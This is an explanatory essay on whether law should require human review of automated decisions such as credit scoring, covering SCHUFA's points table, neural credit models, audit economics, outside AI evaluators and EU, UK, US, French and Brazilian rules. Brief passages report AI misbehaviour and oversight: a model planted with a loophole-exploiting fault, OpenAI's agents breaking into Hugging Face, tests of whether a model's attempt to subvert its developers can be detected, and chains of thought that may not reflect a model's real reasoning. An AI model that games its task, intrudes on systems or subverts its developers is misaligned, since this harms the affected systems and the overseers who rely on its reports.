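# Should the law require people to audit machine-learning decisions by hand, and what would it cost?

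## What does it mean to audit a machine's decision by hand?

Auditing a machine's decision by hand means having a person examine an individual decision that a computer model made about somebody, before or after it takes effect. Banks, employers, hospitals and public offices use such models to approve credit, sort job applicants, suggest diagnoses and assess benefit claims. The models are fast and cheap to run, but they make mistakes, and the people affected often cannot tell why they got a particular result. Several legal systems therefore give people a right to an explanation or a human review. People disagree about whether the law should go further and require hand audits, partly because they use the phrase for quite different activities.

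An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes, or largely settles, from data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a decision is still in effect automated when a human operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

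### One refused loan

Suppose a woman asks a lender for €10,000. The lender's computer gathers her past payments, the age of her bank accounts, her address and her recent credit enquiries, and a model turns these data into a score. She scores 671, below the threshold of 700 that the lender has set, so the computer sends her a refusal, which is all she sees of the process.

The invented applicant's credit score could come from a table that fits on a page. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, has used such a table since March 2026. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a study of complaints, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) reports that the bureau covers nearly every adult in the country. The new score adds up points for twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999. The German technology site mobiFlip lists the points in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, so anyone can work out the applicant's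 total.

| Criterion | Invented applicant's record | Points | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | none | 264 | 264 |
| Oldest bank contract | 22 years | 69 | 69 |
| Oldest credit card | 16 years | 81 | 81 |
| Time at current address | four months | 0 | 94 |
| Newest revolving credit line | none held | 36 | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past 12 months | none | 117 | 117 |
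| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | four | 0 | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | none | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | six years | 0 | 61 |
| Status of instalment loans | one still open | 0 | 19 |
| Mortgage | none | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | done | 38 | 38 |
| Total | | 671 | 999 |

This is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to work through its whole calculation. The points come from past cases. SCHUFA says it assigns a person to statistical groups whose members had similar data in the past. It gives up to 94 points for a long stay at one address because, according to its statistics, people who moved recently are more likely to have trouble paying.

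A large neural network also learns from past cases, but its calculations are too large for anyone to do by hand. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the digital bank Nubank uses for credit decisions about more than 100 million customers. It has about 330 million weights, which are numbers that multiply the inputs and the results of earlier steps. Training starts with weights that predict badly. An algorithm makes a prediction, compares it with what happened, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. Nubank's network first learned this way to predict the next item in customers' transaction histories. The bank then tuned it on 203 million rows, each describing a customer at a certain date and recording whether that customer was 65 days late on a payment six months later.

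No engineer chose the weights one by one, and no single weight stands for "address" or any other concept a loan officer would recognize. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need about ten years to work through the weights once. The network repeats this for every fragment of a customer's history, up to 2,048 fragments. It is therefore a complex model, with too many interacting parts for a person to work through.

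Lenders put up with this because large models can predict defaults better. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) at the fintech company Revolut tested networks of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion weights on past credit data. On a measure of how well a model picks out the few customers who default, the three beat the company's existing approach by 70%, 98% and 130%. On a more forgiving measure, of how well a model ranks customers overall, the gains were 6%, 10% and 12%. Larger networks did better on both, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the measure, and none of the models was tested in live lending.

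The company that builds a model is its developer, and the one that uses it to decide about people is its deployer. Nubank is both. SCHUFA develops a score that a bank deploys, so a refused customer may have to ask both SCHUFA and the bank.

### Deciding again, checking the reason, tracing the sum

Suppose the invented applicant's record is wrong. She has lived in the same flat for 21 years, but the town renamed her street four months ago and a clerk entered the new name as a new address. What a hand audit would find depends on what the auditor does.

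In a case review, the auditor opens the file and decides the application again. A loan officer who does this looks at salary, rent and bank statements, and may well approve a loan that the model refused. But the officer would not learn why the model refused the applicant, and would notice the mistaken address only if another paper in the file contradicted it. The disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the model may have erred or this officer may be more generous than other officers.

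Or the auditor might check the reason in the refusal letter against the facts. Suppose the letter gives "short time at current address". An old electricity bill shows that this is false, and the points table shows that it mattered: 21 years at one address earns 94 points, which lifts her score from 671 to 765, over the threshold. With a complex model, the auditor could still check whether the reason was true, but not whether it mattered. The reason would usually come from a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision and which may not match what the model did. If the letter had said "no mortgage", the auditor could have confirmed that she had none, even though this had perhaps played no part in the refusal.

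Even when a model is simple, errors in its input data can be hard to correct. One customer in vzbv's collection disputed the recorded age of an address. The customer said SCHUFA would correct it only if given a residence certificate, which the customer would have to pay for, and would not say where the date came from. vzbv's advisers picked out striking cases, so these complaints can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur.

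Finally, the auditor might trace the model's own calculation. For the points table, this takes a minute. The auditor adds the twelve numbers, gets 671, and notes that it is below 700. A trace would expose an addition error or a mistyped threshold. It would miss the mistaken address, because zero is the right number of points for a four-month stay, and it would not show whether 94 points is a sensible weight for an address. A man with more than €300,000 in ready money and no debts complained to a consumer centre about his score of 695. Another customer, who asked for a review, reported being told only that the score was correct, which was probably true of the arithmetic.

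A trace also covers only the model being traced. In September 2026, the press reported that SCHUFA was offering companies other, more complex ratings. According to the dpa-AFX article *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, the bureau replied that it wants to cut its roughly 50 scores to a few, and that the new score should make up a good 80% of them by the end of 2028. It also confirmed that a few large customers buy summary data for their own risk models, and stressed that banks decide by internal rules. So a bank's customer can add up the public score correctly and still not know what the bank did with it.

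Nobody can work through a neural network's calculation by hand. If the lender uses a language model, the model often produces written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The chain of thought is also output, so researchers have to test whether it matches the calculation that led to the refusal, even though it reads like a record of that calculation.

### Before, on request, or afterwards

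The effect of a human check depends on when it happens. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who acts as a gate from one who acts as a switch. An officer is a gate if no refusal can go out without their approval, and a switch if refusals go out by default but the officer can stop them. Either can save the invented applicant from a wrong refusal if they act before it takes effect. A bank that holds the day's refusals overnight and checks them in a batch is still checking in time. The EDPS calls the period before a decision takes effect the most consequential stage for human oversight.

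Review on request starts later, when the refused person complains. It costs far less, since most people never ask, and it directs effort to cases where somebody believes there is a mistake. But the hypothetical applicant can get a review only if she knows that a model refused her and that she may object. The errors that reach the reviewer are also nearly all mistaken refusals, because hardly anybody complains that the bank lent them too much.

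A lender can also audit a sample of finished decisions. In *Human review*, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to record their sampling method, sample size and target accuracy, and to log every case in which a reviewer overrides the model, with the reason. By then the invented applicant has already been refused, and unless the lender reopens the sampled files, the audit changes only future decisions, through a repaired model or a new threshold. At any of these stages, most of the laws in question require what lawyers call meaningful human review, which means review by someone with the information, competence and authority to change the decision.

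All of these are hand audits, because at some point a person reads a file. A system audit tests a model's results over many cases without examining each decision. It might compare predicted with actual defaults, or approval rates between groups of applicants. Nubank's engineers had software compare current transaction records with older snapshots of the same records. They found that when customers prepaid certain "buy now, pay later" purchases, the timestamps changed, so information from the future leaked into the data. An officer reading one file would probably have missed this, since each record looks normal by itself. A system audit could also show whether 94 points for an address is justified, but comparing averages would not reveal that one applicant's address is wrong because a street was renamed. A hand audit could find that error.

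### What counts as a wrong decision

Suppose the applicant's lender, also hypothetical, uses a model that decides 1,000,000 applications a year and gets 5% of them wrong. That is 50,000 wrong decisions a year, or about 137 a day.

By the obvious test, a lender's decision was wrong if it refused someone who would have repaid or approved someone who did not. But the lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the lender sees an applicant's data, computes a score, compares it with a threshold, and observes the outcome only if the applicant passes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications and 53,367 loans in the 2012 records of the American lending platform LendingClub. Of those loans, 8,644 went bad, but nobody knows how the other 337,277 applications, 86% of the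 total, would have turned out. A German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. The bank turned away the 5,780 it thought most likely to default, so the people it accepted are a poor guide to them. Checks that use only approved applicants therefore misstate how accurate a lending model is, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports from earlier research.

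*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for two views of the refused applicant's repayment. Either the outcome exists but is hidden, or it never existed because there was no loan. On the second view, even a more diligent auditor could not find out whether she would have repaid, because there is no such fact. A lender can lend to some people whom its model would refuse and see whether they repay. The lender then learns about refused applicants as a group, at the price of some bad loans, but this doesn't settle the invented applicant's own case.

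Approved loans are not much easier to judge. If a lender knowingly accepts a 4% risk of default on each loan, it expects four in every hundred borrowers to default, and all four approvals may still have been sound.

For the invented lender, a wrong decision is one that a careful reviewer would have decided the other way, given a correct and complete file and the lender's own lending standard. The refusal over the renamed street is wrong in this sense, whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan. Because the definition takes the lending standard as given, refusing the man with €300,000 could count as right. Reasonable reviewers will also disagree about borderline files. The 5% is assumed, and a real lender would have to estimate it.

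Once "wrong" is defined, we can measure the reviewers' accuracy too. Suppose people review all 1,000,000 of the invented lender's decisions and correct 30,000 of the 50,000 wrong ones. Their catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that they correct, is 60%. If they also overturn 9,500 of the 950,000 right decisions, their false correction rate is 1%. The lender then ends the year with 29,500 wrong decisions, made up of 20,000 that the reviewers missed and 9,500 that they introduced.

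These checks are possible only if somebody has kept the file, recorded the reason and, where the model allows it, published the points. Would developers and lenders do that without a law requiring it? If a law did require it, could people do the checks well enough to make them worthwhile, at a cost that lenders and their customers could bear?

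## Would developers make decisions checkable if no law required it?

A lender can keep records, give true reasons for its decisions and have a person review them without a law requiring it. The argument for a law is that most lenders and developers won't do this properly, because the company that pays for checkable decisions gets only a small part of the benefit. That argument depends on several claims about costs and benefits, any of which can be false for a particular company.

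### Who pays and who gains

Making decisions checkable costs money, because somebody has to design a model that people can follow, or build tools to explain one they can't, and then store the records and answer questions. It may also reduce accuracy if the best model for the job is a large neural network. These drawbacks matter only if the developer cannot get an equally good and readable model for about the same price. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) cites a 2019 McKinsey survey in which 39% of respondents saw a risk in poor explainability but only 21% said they were addressing it. That fits the argument that cost discourages developers, although companies neglect risks for many other reasons.

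Checkable decisions largely benefit the people the model judges, who did not choose the model. In *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO counts this among the market failures that justify its intervention. It argues that when automated decisions go wrong, the harm often falls on individuals as delay, stress or unfair treatment, and that in parts of the public sector they can't switch to another provider.

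Suppose the lender would have earned €300 on a loan to the woman with the renamed street, and that after being refused she borrows elsewhere at a higher rate and pays €1,200 more. If finding and fixing a mistake like this costs the lender €600, it will leave the mistake alone, even though doing so would make the two of them €900 worse off in total than correcting it.

This reasoning applies much less to wrong approvals, because the lender risks its own money and sees whether the borrower repays. It doesn't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Competition corrects some wrong refusals, since a rival that spotted them could profit by lending to those applicants, but without a legal requirement a lender still has more reason to look for wrong approvals.

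A reviewable record can also help somebody sue. The telecoms company Orange warns in *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems* that disclosure can expose companies to lawsuits and regulators. It adds that an attacker who collects enough of a model's predictions and explanations can build a faithful copy of the model. The threat of lawsuits discourages record-keeping only if claimants can obtain the records and courts treat a documented mistake more harshly than a missing file. If courts presumed that a lender without records was at fault, keeping records would protect the lender.

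### Selling a secret

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) centres her argument on the profit motive in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Rudin compared it with a model that a computer search produced from Florida data. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

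Nobody can charge much for a rule that fits in a sentence, and Rudin saw no clear business model for one. Experts designed COMPAS, which isn't complex in the way a neural network is, and Rudin concluded from its documentation that people could follow it if the company published it. Keeping it secret therefore protected the product without improving its predictions.

Rudin supposed a 1% chance of a typing error in each of the 130 entries behind a COMPAS risk score. At that rate, nearly three forms in four would contain at least one error. A prisoner might serve a longer sentence because of such an error, while the company that sells the score loses nothing.

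Rudin also disputed the premise that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that come in well-organised, meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped far more, because it led her team to errors in the data. If she is right, making decisions checkable sacrifices less accuracy than developers suppose. That would also make her account of the motive more damning, because companies would be choosing opacity without gaining accuracy.

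Lambin and Raizonville start from the opposite premise and cite research in which interpretability reduces accuracy. Revolut found that larger networks predicted default better, which seems to support them, but it compared its networks with its own existing approach, not with the best readable model a skilled team could build. Rudin conceded that such models take more effort and expertise, which many organisations lack, so a company may not look for a readable model even where one could match a complex one. She saw policy as the only way round the profit motive, and proposed barring black boxes from some high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

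The cost of explaining a decision also depends on the kind of model. Software can test a lender's model by changing one input at a time, such as the months at an address, and recording when a refusal becomes an approval. This method explains much less about a general-purpose system whose answer depends more on its internal state than on the question. A duty to explain would therefore cost most for systems whose internal concepts don't match human ones. People who fear losing control of AI would count this in the duty's favour, because the higher cost would push developers towards systems that people can understand.

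That point is fairly weak, however. A broad law would hamper useful software, a narrow one would leave loopholes, and developers and regulators would disagree over which explanations were good enough. General-purpose systems are also harder to test than credit models, and a developer could falsely claim to have found the internal belief that led a model to its answer.

### How an audit can backfire

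Lambin and Raizonville built a mathematical model of a firm and a regulator, and found that legal pressure is not always better than none.

In their model, a firm runs an algorithm that may harm society, which they call misconduct. The firm chooses how explainable the algorithm will be, written *x*, and how likely it is to be free of misconduct, written *p*. The regulator chooses how often to audit, written *m*. The firm tries to make this sum as small as possible:

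C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) · m · η(x) · F

C(x) is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would be without regulation. Ψ(x, p) is what the firm spends on preventing misconduct, and it falls as explainability *x* rises, because people find faults more easily in an algorithm they understand. The remaining term is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct, the chance of an audit, the chance η(x) that an audit proves the misconduct, and the fine F. The regulator weighs the cost of auditing against the harm that audits prevent.

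If nobody audits, the expected fine is zero, so the firm neither prevents misconduct nor makes its algorithm more explainable. This is close to an assumption, since the model defines the starting level of explainability as the one the firm would choose without regulation. The model's contribution is its account of how the firm responds once audits begin. Explainability then makes the firm's own checks cheaper, but it may also make the auditor better at catching the firm.

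The invented lender can illustrate both effects. It faces a 50% chance of an audit and a €10 million fine if the auditor proves misconduct.

| Lender's model | Chance of misconduct | Chance that an audit proves it | Expected fine | Building, checking and repairs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 20% | 20% | €200,000 | €600,000 | €800,000 |
| Readable, but no help to the auditor | 20% | 20% | €200,000 | €300,000 | €500,000 |
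| Readable, and a help to the auditor | 20% | 80% | €800,000 | €300,000 | €1,100,000 |
| Readable, a help to the auditor, and the lender repairs most faults | 5% | 80% | €200,000 | €400,000 | €600,000 |

The lender picks the readable model if it helps only the lender. If the model also helps the auditor, the lender's choice depends on the cost of repairs. At the €100,000 in the table, the lender still picks the readable model. If repairs cost more than €300,000, the lender would do better to use an opaque model and accept the risk.

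Lambin and Raizonville prove that firms invest in explainability when it greatly cuts their compliance costs without much improving the audits. Otherwise, firms make their algorithms less explainable than they would have been with no regulator, which the two economists call obfuscation. Obfuscation is more likely when the firm profits from the misconduct or when its internal checks are expensive. If an auditor can detect nothing in the firm's original algorithm, the regulator doesn't audit and the firm doesn't comply, which is how the economists explain the black boxes already in use.

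Making firms disclose how explainable their algorithms are can help or hurt. If explainability doesn't affect the quality of audits, disclosure helps. A firm with an explainable algorithm signals that it probably complies, so the regulator audits it less often, and other firms have a reason to make their algorithms explainable too. But a regulator may instead audit firms with explainable algorithms more, because its audits succeed there, and this punishes them for being explainable. The published version of *From Black Box to Glass Box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025) warns that audits may then lead more firms to use black boxes.

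The result is a theorem about a hypothetical firm, and nobody has measured how much explainability helps real auditors. It also assumes that the regulator must prove misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville note that firms would have much stronger reasons to be explainable if they had to prove their innocence. In the setting they study, they suggest a minimum standard of explainability for cases where audits alone would lead firms to make their decisions harder to check.

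### Reasons to do it anyway

Developers do want to understand their own models, if only to repair them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in which one team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of tools that look inside the network. Nubank's engineers, who found information from the future leaking into their data, also had a clear business reason to look for faults.

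Debugging makes a model checkable for its developers, but they needn't show anyone else what they find. They look for faults that recur across many decisions, since those hurt the product. An engineer improving the invented lender's model would have little reason to look for a fault caused by one renamed street.

Customers might demand decisions that are easier to check. Amodei writes that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" to using AI for mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions, and that Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations. This is the best argument that the market can give developers some incentive, but the mortgage lenders in his example want explanations because the law requires them. The example suggests that a legal duty on deployers can also influence developers, because deployers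 will look for models that let them comply.

Regulators can also weaken that demand. According to the newsletter article *The Diligence Wall*, American bank regulators replaced their fifteen-year-old guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, and the regulators won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

Liability could also give developers a reason to make decisions checkable, if it falls on somebody who can act. A lender that had to compensate wrongly refused applicants would want to know why its model refused them, and would press the developer to explain. Rudin complained that the company behind COMPAS never bore the consequences of the tool's errors. But if the applicant must prove the fault, a lender may still be safer keeping few records.

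Amodei argued against forcing companies to look inside their models, at least at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He had in mind something like a brain scan for the most powerful models. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. His objection is much weaker against a rule that lenders keep the file on each application and give the true reason for a refusal, since lenders already know how to do both.

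Companies' own accounts suggest that a good deal of checking happens anyway. *AI Adoption Research*, from the British government's science and technology department (DSIT), reports on a phone survey of 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. Of the 700 that used AI, 84% described at least some human input or checking of AI outputs, and 67% described a significant amount. Only 2% said they did none.

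These firms reported on their own practices, usually through the person responsible for technology, and most weren't describing decisions like the refused loan. About 85% used AI to process or write text, and marketing and administration were among the most common uses. In longer follow-up interviews, only a few firms had a set procedure for checking. More often, the person who had used the tool looked over the result, as when an employee proofread a blog post that ChatGPT had drafted. The incentive argument predicts this kind of checking, since a bad blog post embarrasses the firm that publishes it.

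Data protection law already applied to decisions about people, so the survey can't show what firms would do without such a law. When the ICO audited AI recruitment tools, it found that even with the law in force, some tools let recruiters exclude candidates by protected characteristics, some inferred gender or ethnicity from names, and there were gaps in testing for accuracy and bias.

### Letting the assessors in

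In the autumn of 2026, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models gave outsiders access, though no law required it. Their earlier record was uneven. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relayed a report that OpenAI was giving evaluators days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4.

The next month Anthropic released a model that it placed at the third of its safety levels. It had promised in 2023 to define the fourth level by then. When Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported this, Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version did contain thresholds for the fourth level. Companies can revise voluntary commitments like this one when they become hard to keep.

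In December 2024, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the assessor Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without "hard constraints", companies can easily persuade themselves to cut testing a little short to stay competitive.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and public alarm grew. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessors, but not to customer data or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish. Reuters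 had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

OpenAI's terms, announced in November, are tighter. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi sets out Apollo's conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

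In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and could talk freely only to approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's control over what the assessors see more harshly, but Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

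thezvi writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to act and is glad that it did, but notes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the agreement to political pressure, and OpenAI itself linked it to commitments under an accord with the White House. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* names Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories too. No statute compelled OpenAI or Anthropic, but they acted after a public scandal, while being watched by a government that could legislate. A lender whose model wrongly refuses people one at a time rarely faces similar pressure.

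Practice also varies a great deal between developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic its highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so anyone relying on voluntary checks depends on which developer built the model. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI are examining models and safeguards, which is closer to a system audit than to a hand audit. If a bank refuses an applicant with the help of one of these models, the assessors' work doesn't give that applicant a file on the decision or a second review of it.

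Whether people can read future models' reasoning also depends partly on developers' goodwill. In June 2026 OpenAI let METR (2026) see the raw chain of thought of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developers. Such checks need reasoning in words that a person can follow, and whether those words match the calculation is a separate question. Sharing today's reasoning doesn't commit a developer to training later models to reason legibly. If a less readable method were cheaper or more accurate, the developer would face the same choice as the invented lender, and its competitors could adopt that method first.

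## What do existing laws require?

European and American laws already impose duties on companies and public offices that use models to make decisions about people. Some require the deployer to explain a decision, some give the person a right to human review on request, and a few put a human in charge of every decision of a certain kind. The EU's AI Act also requires systems that people can oversee and stop. Of these requirements, only the human reviews are hand audits. An explanation lets a refused applicant check the file herself, and a system that people can oversee makes checks possible without setting how many anyone must do. New York City's rule on hiring tools requires a bias audit, which is a system audit rather than a hand audit.

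| Law | Starts | Kind of duty | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | May 2018 | Explanation, review on request | Explain the logic of a solely automated decision and let the person contest it with a human |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | 20 November 2026 | Explanation, review on request | Explain and review a credit assessment that involves automated processing |
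| EU AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Explanation | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 for credit, hiring and similar uses | System that people can oversee; a reviewer for every decision in remote biometric identification | Assign competent people who can override or stop the system; have two people confirm each biometric match |
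| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | February 2026 | Explanation, review on request | Inform the person, hear their side and provide human intervention |
| French Constitutional Council, Decision 2018-765 DC | June 2018 | Explanation | In public offices, explain in detail how the algorithm handled the case |
| Brazilian data protection law, Article 20 | September 2020 | Explanation, review on request | Review the decision, though a machine may do it |
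| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Explanation, review on request | Describe the model's role after a refusal; offer human review where commercially reasonable |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | Explanation, review on request | Explain the logic; offer an opt-out or, in many cases, a human appeal |
| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | A human check of each output used | Use no output that a human cannot corroborate |
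| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A reviewer for every decision of one kind | Have a clinician make each finding on medical necessity |

### Explaining a refusal

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The leading case on those words began when a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month phone contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed the customer's creditworthiness. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law by neither explaining the logic nor adequately justifying its failure to do so. The court responsible for enforcing that finding did not know what to require of the agency, so it asked the Court of Justice of the EU, according to the latter's press release.

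In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a formula is not enough because few people could understand it, but the agency must still explain the calculation, however complicated it is. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the agency's.

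A lender could meet this standard for the invented applicant with one sentence: "With 21 years at your address, your score would have been 765, above our threshold of 700." It could write a similar sentence about a neural network by changing one input and running the network again, so the ruling doesn't require anyone to use an interpretable model. The ruling also leaves the auditing to the applicant, because she, unlike the lender, knows that the town renamed her street. She can catch the error this way only if she asks and the lender happens to vary the input that is wrong.

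The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, adds a right to an explanation for people refused by a human who used a model. Under Article 86, a person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must significantly affect the person and rest on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, which includes credit scoring. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most where a loan officer made the final decision and the GDPR's Article 15 may not apply.

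Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. This duty doesn't include describing the model.

France has the strictest explanation rule of those compared here, though only for public offices. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let the administration decide individual cases by algorithm alone. The Council accepted the law because of its safeguards. The office must disclose that it used an algorithm, and it may not decide an appeal by algorithm alone. The Council added that the office must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it handled their case. The office therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the office's control and validation.

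The French limit on algorithms that revise their own rules is narrower than a ban on machine learning. If an office trains a model on past cases, tests it and then freezes it, the model no longer revises its own rules. The duty to explain in detail is probably harder to meet with a neural network. An office could report what change in the inputs would have reversed the outcome, as the Court of Justice suggested for credit scores, but a French judge might not accept that as a detailed account of how the network handled the case.

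### Asking for a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The article does not specify what the human must read or how long the review should take.

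For consumer loans, the EU has since gone further. Article 18 of its 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, even if an officer makes the decision. The applicant may ask for an explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive requires member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Under them, a lender would have to let an applicant who asked show her electricity bill to a human, even if a human had signed the refusal.

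Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed a company in the UK to let a machine take a significant decision alone without consent, a contract or a special law, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention. A British loan applicant therefore has much the same remedies after a refusal as a German one, but the lender has less to justify beforehand. The ICO's guidance gives practical advice, for example on samples and on logging overrides, but the Act doesn't specify how many decisions a person must check.

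From 1 January 2027, rules from California's privacy regulator will require businesses to tell people in advance when they use automated technology for significant decisions, explain its logic on request, and let people opt out. A business can generally refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision. These rules will do little for most bank customers, because California's privacy law excludes personal data that the main federal law on financial privacy already covers.

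Brazil's government considered whether the reviewer must be human. The country's 2018 data protection law gave people the right to have a "natural person", meaning a human, review decisions made by a machine alone. President Michel Temer removed the words "natural person" by decree that December. Congress restored the requirement in 2019, in a paragraph that also required the data protection authority to consider an organisation's nature and size or the volume of its data processing. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph that July.

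According to the veto message, human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. It would also interfere with credit-risk analysis, reduce the credit available to consumers, and so affect inflation and monetary policy. Congress let the veto stand, so a Brazilian lender may answer a request for review by running another program.

The message gave no figures for these effects. Its objection is much stronger against a duty to review every decision than against the text Bolsonaro vetoed, which would have required human review only on request and let the authority ease the duty for small firms. Still, the veto is a rare case of a government rejecting mandatory human review explicitly because of its expected effect on lending.

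### Oversight with no set number of checks

The AI Act's main duties concern the system more than the individual decision. The current text on human oversight, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that the deployer's staff can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

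Deployers have their own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell people that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A bank that follows the EU's financial rules on internal governance counts as having met the Act's main monitoring duty.

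Neither article requires a person to examine a set number or share of lending decisions. The invented lender could arguably satisfy the Act by giving one well-trained analyst a screen of daily refusal rates, the power to override any result and a button to halt the model, even if nobody ever opened the file with the renamed street.

EU lawmakers postponed these duties in July 2026 because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market or in use before the start date are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must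 comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If the invented lender launched its model in November 2027 and never redesigned it, it might never have to comply with these articles for that model.

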